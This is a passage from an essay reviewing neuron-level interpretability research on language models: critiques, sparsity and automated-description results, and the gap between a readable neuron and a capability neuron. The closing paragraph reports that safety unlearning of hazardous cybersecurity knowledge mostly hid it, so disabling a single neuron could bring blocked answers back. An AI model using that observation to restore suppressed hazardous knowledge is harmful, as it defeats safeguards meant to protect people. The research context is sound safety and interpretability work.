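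Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two harsher judgements. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent don't necessarily conflict, because one can give a neuron a sensible label without knowing how it works with thousands of others to produce an answer.

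Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) address some of the complaints about evidence in a technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which appeared on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. When they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the selected blocks, the model's loss on text rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced how earlier neurons activate each neuron and how later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest, but they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

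They also tested whether written descriptions of neurons could predict anything new. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with the model's predictions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablation.

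These results go well beyond finding a theme in a grid of examples. But the 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time in both directions, only about 2 per cent of the passages the judge picks out of ordinary text would strongly activate the neuron.

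The sparsity result also needs care, because a small share of a large model is still many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected blocks and left another, always-active block untouched. The post repeats the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold, from roughly 14,000 to 290,000 based on the models' dimensions.

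Preserving predictions on general text is much harder than preserving one narrow capability, so we can't infer from these counts how many neurons a task like verb agreement needs. But the counts do show that each prediction can depend on more neurons even as those neurons become a smaller fraction of the model.

### A readable neuron need not be responsible for a capability

The audits examine what a neuron responds to or contributes, whereas calling it a capability neuron is a claim about how much of a skill depends on it. Suppose a model prefers "Paris" over "Rome" by 6 logits, and twenty neurons contribute 0.3 each. One may respond to France, another to towers and another to capital cities. Every neuron could have a clear meaning, yet disabling any one would remove only 5 per cent of the preference, and copying any one would recover only 5 per cent.

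Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpret each neuron by both what activates it and what it adds to the output. They found that making a model get a real-world fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They see facts as distributed but still readable. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases.

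One example, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a neuron that promotes the word "John" for two unrelated facts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its output has one simple meaning, which the automated description of its activations missed. Still, it is not a knowledge neuron for either fact. It would fail the test of specificity, since disabling it could affect both, and an earlier part of the network must already have computed that "John" is relevant.

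A neuron might also be hard to describe but still responsible for a capability. For example, it might be indispensable for closing brackets and also respond to something unrelated. Sorting neurons by how easy they are to describe would miss it.

Readable neurons can be useful without being responsible for a skill. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text and steer models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Steering a model towards a behaviour it can already produce tests a switch, like the one for writing French, and doesn't locate the knowledge behind the behaviour.

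The same experiments included models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A neuron can therefore be necessary for blocking an answer, so that disabling it brings the answer back, while the facts remain spread over other neurons.
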